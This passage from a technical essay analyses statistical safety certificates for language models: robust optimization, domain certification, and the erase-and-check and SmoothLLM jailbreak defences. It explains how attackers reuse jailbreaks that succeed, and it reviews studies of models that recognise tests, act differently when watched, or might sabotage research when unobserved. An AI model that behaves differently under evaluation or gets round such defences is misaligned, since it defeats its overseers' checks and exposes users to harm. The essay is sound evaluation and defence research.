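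In the running example, the worst-case shift in prompts within 0.1 nats makes every failing case about 39 times as common as a passing one. To produce this shift, users would have to send more of the requests that the model gets wrong without also sending more of the similar requests that it handles well. An attacker might do this, but ordinary users don't know which requests the model gets wrong.

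De Klerk and colleagues instead allow only distributions with a smooth density, described by a polynomial of limited degree. A low degree prevents the density from rising sharply at a single point. As the degree increases, the worst case rises towards the standard one. The method also takes more computing time. With polynomials of degree four, a 768-dimensional text embedding would require matrices with about 296,000 rows, so the method is practical only after reducing the embedding to a few dimensions. The developer would also need a reason to believe that real shifts are smooth in those dimensions.

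In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) assume that the data consist of independent parts, which excludes implausible distributions and reduces the amount of data required. In 12 dimensions, halving the radius of a Wasserstein set that allows for sampling error takes about 4,000 times as many samples. If the data split into six independent pairs of dimensions, it takes roughly four times as many. However, the confidence levels multiply, so six sets with 99% confidence each have only 94% confidence together.

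Independence is plausible for robots that face separate disturbances, one of Chaouach and colleagues' examples, but much less so for prompts, whose topic, language and length tend to be correlated.

Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023) take a different approach in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*. They note that a standard ambiguity set keeps every candidate distribution close to the sample in all directions, including those that don't affect the cost. Their method uses part of the data to find a promising decision and the rest to calculate an upper bound on its expected cost. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution under which that decision's expected cost is no more than the bound.

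They tested it on a simulated city with 50 points of interest, where a company had to place three bicycle stations. At 99% confidence, their method gave lower cost bounds and better locations than KL, total variation and Wasserstein sets. Those sets needed fairly large samples to give any useful bound.

Certificates for a fixed model already have this advantage, because the Clopper-Pearson method bounds the failure rate directly. They are conservative because they allow for shift, and a cost-aware set does not reduce that allowance.

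### When relative entropy is the least pessimistic choice

A theorem in *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) seems to settle which set of distributions to use. It concerns methods that predict a decision's expected cost from a sample. A prediction is a disappointment if the true expected cost turns out to be higher. The probability of a disappointment must fall exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate r that the user chooses, whatever the true distribution is. Among all methods that meet this requirement, the least pessimistic one predicts the worst-case expected cost over the distributions within relative entropy (KL divergence) r of the sample.

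The theorem assumes finitely many possible outcomes and independent samples, and its guarantee holds in the limit of large samples. Most importantly, it assumes that future outcomes come from the same distribution as the sample. It is therefore about sampling error, with r as a statistical radius, and doesn't show that a KL set is the least pessimistic way to cover a change in the prompts. When one topic grew from 1% to 5% of traffic, a limit on density ratios gave a bound that was a quarter of the KL set's.

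The set in the theorem also measures divergence in the opposite direction from the shift sets. The shift sets use KL(Q, P), which excludes prompts that P could never produce. Van Parys and colleagues use the divergence of the sample from each candidate distribution, so their set includes distributions with outcomes that the sample lacks. Including them is essential when a test finds no failures. With the statistical radius worked out earlier, ln(20)/n, their set gives exactly the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound that the tester in the running example has been using.

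*A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2021) extended the result to some kinds of dependent data, such as sequences in which each value depends on the one before. The shape of the best set then depends on the process that generates the data. This could in principle help with conversations, whose turns aren't independent. But the tester would need a model of how people talk to a chatbot with a limited number of unknown parameters, and nobody has a reliable one.

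### Robust training of language models

Li nevertheless reported gains from using DRO to choose the instructions that a language model receives before a task. Over 32 tasks, mean accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 71.9% for the non-robust version of the same search. The robust version did better on 18 tasks, equally well on eight and worse on six, including a drop of 11 percentage points on finding antonyms. The search scores answers as right or wrong, but its adversary reweights whole tasks rather than individual cases, so Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out a benefit.

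Li's claims about shift are harder to accept. Accuracy on rewriting text in a formal style rises from 61.3% to between 85% and 90% in the abstract, but only from 63% to 68% in the table of results by task. The comparison of methods under shift is also missing many results, including all those for one of the two standard alternatives.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses shifts in people's preferences rather than in their prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which a person or a reward model preferred. In a small test with GPT-2, the team trained models on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated them on preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the preferences stayed close to those in training,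 but the robust versions did better after a larger shift.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the results on standard benchmarks were mixed. The score for following instructions rose from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, and the score for competition mathematics rose from 0.03 to as much as 0.24. The score for multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower. A mathematics score of 0.03 is so low that ordinary DPO may have damaged the model's ability to do mathematics, in which case part of the gain comes from avoiding that damage.

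Xu and colleagues' theory also suggests that robust training needs more data. For a simplified class of models trained on n examples, they prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) with robust training and n^(−1/2) with ordinary DPO. If these rates are exact, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with robust training and four times as much with ordinary DPO. It is not known whether a better proof could close the gap.

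The experiments used approximations of the methods analysed. The Wasserstein version replaces the adversary with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes. The result that justifies this penalty requires the radius to shrink as the sample grows, so it doesn't cover a shift of fixed size.

Jin and colleagues applied DRO within each response, giving more weight to the segments with the highest losses. Compared with the same training without DRO, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by up to 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions matched the best robust result on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval, another programming test, the KL version lost 2.4 points, or four of the 164 problems. Training with DRO took 16% to 17% longer.

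None of these studies bounded how often a model would fail in deployment. Their ambiguity sets cover tasks, preferences or segments of a response, and their results are improvements on benchmarks the researchers chose. To get a certificate, a developer would have to test the finished model on a fresh sample of prompts, as with any other model. If a robustly trained model and an ordinary one both pass all 3,000 prompts in such a sample, they get the same certificate at every f-divergence radius.

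## Do these guarantees survive attackers and models that recognise tests?

Unlike an ordinary user, an attacker looks for prompts on which the model fails. Suppose the model in the running example actually fails on 0.1% of prompts. Even an attacker who draws prompts at random from P has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 3,000 tries. They can then send the prompt that worked as often as they like, so its density ratio has no useful limit.

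Attackers can also write prompts that have zero probability under P, which makes the density ratio infinite. They adapt to defences as well. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that newer attacks have repeatedly got past defences built for earlier ones, first in computer vision and then in language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the same cycle. Unlike homework questions, which recur every year whatever the developer does, future attacks depend on current defences, so old logs are a poor guide to them.

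A total-variation set can still cover attackers if they send only a small share of the traffic. If that share is at most 0.1% and the rest follows P, the bound in the running example rises only to 0.2%. But at ten million queries a day, that bound would still hold if all 10,000 of the attackers' prompts succeeded. That may be tolerable for rude replies, but even one success is too many if the response helps someone build a weapon. For such harms, the developer needs a limit on the failure probability of every prompt.

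### Bounds that hold for every prompt

If the ambiguity set grows until it contains every distribution over prompts, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst prompt. The worst-case risk is then

R* = sup f(x), over all prompts x.

Sampling cannot bring the upper bound on the failure rate for the worst prompt below 100%, because even after testing three million prompts without a failure, there could still be another prompt that always fails. A useful bound has to come from how the system is built.

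*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for chatbots that should stay on one topic, such as health advice. An atomic certificate is an upper bound ε on the probability that the system M produces a particular response y, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate is a single ε that bounds this probability for each response in a forbidden set.

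Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. A large general model L writes a response y to the prompt x. A small guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted topic, then computes how probable y is as a piece of text, without seeing the prompt. The system releases the response only if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k · N,

where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold that the developer sets. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, after which the system declines to answer.

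The rule releases y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so no single try can produce and release y with a higher probability than that. Adding up the T tries gives

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can't change the bound. In effect, VALID limits the density ratio of responses instead of prompts, with G in place of P.

Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and a response has 50 tokens. If the response is off-topic and G gives its tokens an average probability of 1/64, G(y) is 2^(−300) and the bound is 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15). If it is on-topic and the average is 1/16, the bound is above 1 and so doesn't limit the response's probability. If an attacker's prompt makes L very likely to write the forbidden response, it also pushes the ratio over the threshold, and the system rejects the response. The system therefore accepts a forbidden response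 only when L was unlikely to write it.

### What domain certificates cost and leave out

For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the general model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They ran similar tests on Shakespeare and on computer science news. When they set k to reject 10% of on-topic responses, 95% of the off-topic responses in each test had a certified probability below 10^(−10). In the medical test, a domain certificate of 10^(−5) required rejecting 15% of on-topic responses. With that certificate, the score on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a certificate of 10^(−10), it fell to 47.7%.

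These probabilities are tiny, but each applies to one exact response, and the same harmful instructions can be worded in many ways. If a text has ten places with ten interchangeable wordings each, it has ten billion versions. A limit of 10^(−10) on each version allows a total probability of 100%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all forbidden responses is intractable, and they certify against a finite list of examples instead. A domain certificate holds for every prompt, but it doesn't bound the total probability of a forbidden response to any of them.

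The guide also can't detect whether a response suits the prompt. For example, "once a year" may correctly answer how often to file a tax return, but not how often to shower. A small guide can't reliably distinguish a true medical statement from its opposite either, so the method may keep a chatbot on topic without making its advice safe.

The loss in usefulness also depends heavily on the guide model and the list of forbidden responses. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested VALID with off-topic responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. VALID rejected more than half of the valid medical responses at every bound below 100%. In their version of the PubMedQA test, it scored 31.8% at a bound of 10^(−5) and 0.4% at 10^(−10), far below the original results. Part of the gap may be because a more varied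 list is harder to certify, since a domain certificate is only as strong as the bound on the worst response in the list.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the guide with a pretrained one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned to separate medical responses from others. The best version scored 72.4% at both levels, against 72.5% with no certificate. It outputs a score for the whole response rather than a probability for the text. The proof allows this because it requires only a positive number that doesn't depend on the prompt.

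But this guide doesn't receive the prompt either. In a test with plausible explanations of false medical claims, it ranked a random true answer above a random false one 92% of the time, compared with 74% to 80% for guides trained from scratch. That is a clear improvement but far from a guarantee of accuracy.

### Limits on what the attacker may change

Other certificates cover the whole prompt but restrict the attack. The earliest, erase-and-check, dates from 2023. It deletes up to d tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of them. When an attacker has added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the request alone.

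This makes certification easy, since the tester only has to measure the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier. They also extended the guarantee to a distribution of harmful requests. If a filter flags all 3,000 requests drawn from the distribution, the tester can be 95% confident that it would flag at least 99.9% of all such requests, even after an attacker has added up to d tokens to each. But attackers also choose the request, and they can pick one that the filter misses. The guarantee also doesn't cover rewording. Checking every version soon becomes impossible, since there are more than 10^20 versions when up to 20 tokens could have been added anywhere in a 100-token prompt.

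SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out in full, assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the text the attacker added have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this isn't true. On two models with 7 billion parameters, success rates fell roughly exponentially with the number of changes but did not reach zero. They assume instead that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The probability α that a single edited copy is safe then satisfies

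α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr(at least k of the edits fall in the attacker's text).

In their worked example, the attacker wrote 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and the defence edits 24 of the 240. They set k to 6 and ε to 5%. At least six edits land in the attacker's text about 98% of the time, so α is at least 93%. With ten copies, the formula for the vote puts the attack's chance of success at about 1 in 50,000.

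The proof behind that figure requires ε to be at most 5% for each attack separately, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε by averaging over many attacks. If one attack in twenty survives every edit and the others never do, the average is also 5%, but the vote fails on that one attack every time. The attackers' success rate is then 5% instead of 0.002%, and adding copies doesn't lower it. This is the difference described earlier between a model that fails occasionally on every prompt and one that always fails on a few. Their data weakly suggest the second pattern, because the fitted success rates level off at 1.3% in one setting and 4.3% in another, however many characters change.

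The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random edits. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that the estimates of ε, which come from two known attack methods, may not apply to other attacks.

### Sampling from known attacks

A tester can also treat attacks as a prompt distribution, as LLMCert-B does with its mixtures of jailbreaks. In a test of Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues combined each of ten prompts with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks. For Qwen3-4B, the certified probability of a safe response was at most 21% on three prompts. On the other seven, the lower bounds ranged from 54% to 79%, and the upper bounds were all 100%.

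Such tests are useful for exposing weaknesses, comparing models on the same attacks, and rechecking a model after a developer changes a defence. But they provide weak guarantees, because a lower bound of 79% allows a fifth of the sampled jailbreaks to work every time, and attackers would soon use only those. An attack invented next year falls outside the tested distribution, so the certificate doesn't limit its success. Zollo and colleagues' bound for red-team queries has the same limitation because it covers only attacks like those in the sample.

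### The same request in a test and in deployment

Attackers change the prompts, but a model can also break a certificate by responding differently to the same request when it recognises a test. Split each input into a request r and its surroundings c, such as the system prompt, earlier messages and the output of tools. Let h(r, c) be the probability that the model fails on the whole input. The failure probabilities for the same request in the test and in deployment are

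f(r) = Σ P(c|r) · h(r, c) and g(r) = Σ Q(c|r) · h(r, c).

Reweighting the requests is valid only if f(r) = g(r). If the test surroundings contain cues that make the model behave better, f(r) is lower than g(r). The deployed failure rate is

R(Q) = Σ Q(r) · f(r) + Σ Q(r) · (g(r) − f(r)).

The test provides evidence only about the first sum, so it can't show the missing failures. If the log records only requests, the difference between testing and deployment is a conditional shift. If the log records the whole input, the difference is a change in the prompts. The density ratio is then infinite on the deployed inputs if every test input contains a cue that deployed inputs lack.

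Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share s of the test inputs, whatever the request. In the running example, its failure rate on the inputs it doesn't recognise could be as high as 0.1%/(1 − s). If nothing in deployment looks like a test, the same bound applies there. The bound is 0.2% if s is 50%, 1% if s is 90% and 10% if s is 99%. If the model recognises every test, the tests put no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

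### How much do models recognise, and does it matter?

Nobody can determine s from a transcript alone. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that frontier models distinguish tests from real use well above chance when asked, which agrees with OpenAI's measurements. But models seldom mention the subject unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. In each, a simple measurement of the network's internal activity separated test prompts from real ones fairly well at the best layer, although the two sets also differed in subject matter. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares voiced suspicion in tests and in live traffic, also warns that silence isn't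 evidence that a model is unaware.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance differed by more than 1% between tests and apparent deployment in only five of 25 models, and another in which voiced suspicion of being tested had little effect. Other experiments found larger effects. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a measured bias in almost all of them. That note could also act as an instruction to behave well, so the result may overstate the effect of subtler cues. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing voiced suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misaligned actions more likely in some cases.

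*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. A test that a model takes for a test of ability could therefore overstate the failure rate rather than understate it. A tester who doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

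A falling failure rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. A new model that fails less often than its predecessor on the same test may be safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

### What realistic tests can restore

If a model recognises a test because the setting looks artificial, a more realistic setting can help. Telling the model that it has been deployed isn't enough. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the style of the prompts revealed the test even though the system prompt described real use.

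Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reverse-engineered the tools and message patterns of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and built a simulation around them. The simulated tasks came from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code. When models had to say which of two transcripts came from a test, most did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time. For these tasks, the simulation had removed most of the cues that these models could detect.

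The same simulation failed to disguise the tests that mattered most, in which models could sabotage safety research. Every model still rated those transcripts as more test-like than real ones, often because the task was sensitive. With its reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they note that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

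Suspicion is harmless if the same sensitive tasks arrive in deployment as often as in the test, because the model is then equally suspicious in both and the test remains representative. In the notation above, P(c|r) and Q(c|r) then match, so f(r) = g(r). Realistic prompts restore the certificate to the extent that they achieve this match. They can't do so for a task that no deployed model has yet received, because there are no real surroundings to copy.

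Removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to justify. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a particular coding style more often in tests than in deployment. Suppressing every voiced suspicion still left a difference between tests and deployment of 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* had more success by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, which made it behave in tests as it did in deployment. Testers can use the altered model to find hidden failures, but a clean result would certify only that model, which is not the one users receive.

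Test recognition doesn't affect VALID's bound, because the proof assumes nothing about how the general model behaves. The bound holds as long as deployment uses the same guide and threshold, and the check uses the probabilities that generated the response. For failures that such a filter can't define, a developer can judge random responses from real traffic. Each response is judged only after the model has written it, so the model has no cue about which responses will be judged. This measures g directly, but only after users have been exposed to the failures.
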